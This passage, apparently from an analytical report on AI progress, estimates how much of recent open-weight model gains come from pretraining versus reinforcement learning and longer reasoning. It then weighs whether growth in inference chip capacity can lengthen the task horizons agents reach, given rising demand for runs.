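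Ivanov used pretraining loss and release date to predict how open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 scored on Epoch AI's index. At the same loss, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points per year. That is 52 percent (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points per year by which the best open-weight models improved overall.

Roughly half of the progress in open-weight models therefore came with a lower loss, which suggests that pretraining was still contributing. The other half includes better reinforcement learning as well as longer reasoning. Like Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, this one pools many models. It uses the release date as a proxy for every improvement that the loss doesn't capture.

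Ord's figures of 63 to 92 percent are inference's share of the gain from turning one model into a reasoning model. They don't measure its share of all recent progress, which would also have to account for gains from pretraining. At OpenAI, those gains were small in 2024 and large in 2026.

### How much inference capacity is available

Agents can't keep getting larger token budgets unless there are enough chips to run them. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from November 2026, is that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while the arithmetic capacity of AI chips grew only 2.6-fold. Running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data, and *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that accounts for both. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of newly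 sold AI chips is doubling every nine months.

If the number of runs stayed the same, each could use 4.6 times as many tokens after a year. In AISI's comparison, horizons grew roughly in proportion to the token budget raised to the power 0.6 to 0.65, so the larger budget would make horizons about 2.5 to 2.7 times as long. AISI's earlier trend, measured at a small fixed budget, implies that horizons grow roughly sixfold in a year. Extra capacity could therefore speed up progress considerably, at least on tasks like AISI's.

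But the number of runs is growing too. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If the number of runs triples while capacity grows 4.6-fold, each run can use only about 1.5 times as many tokens, and the larger budgets would lengthen horizons by about 30 percent.
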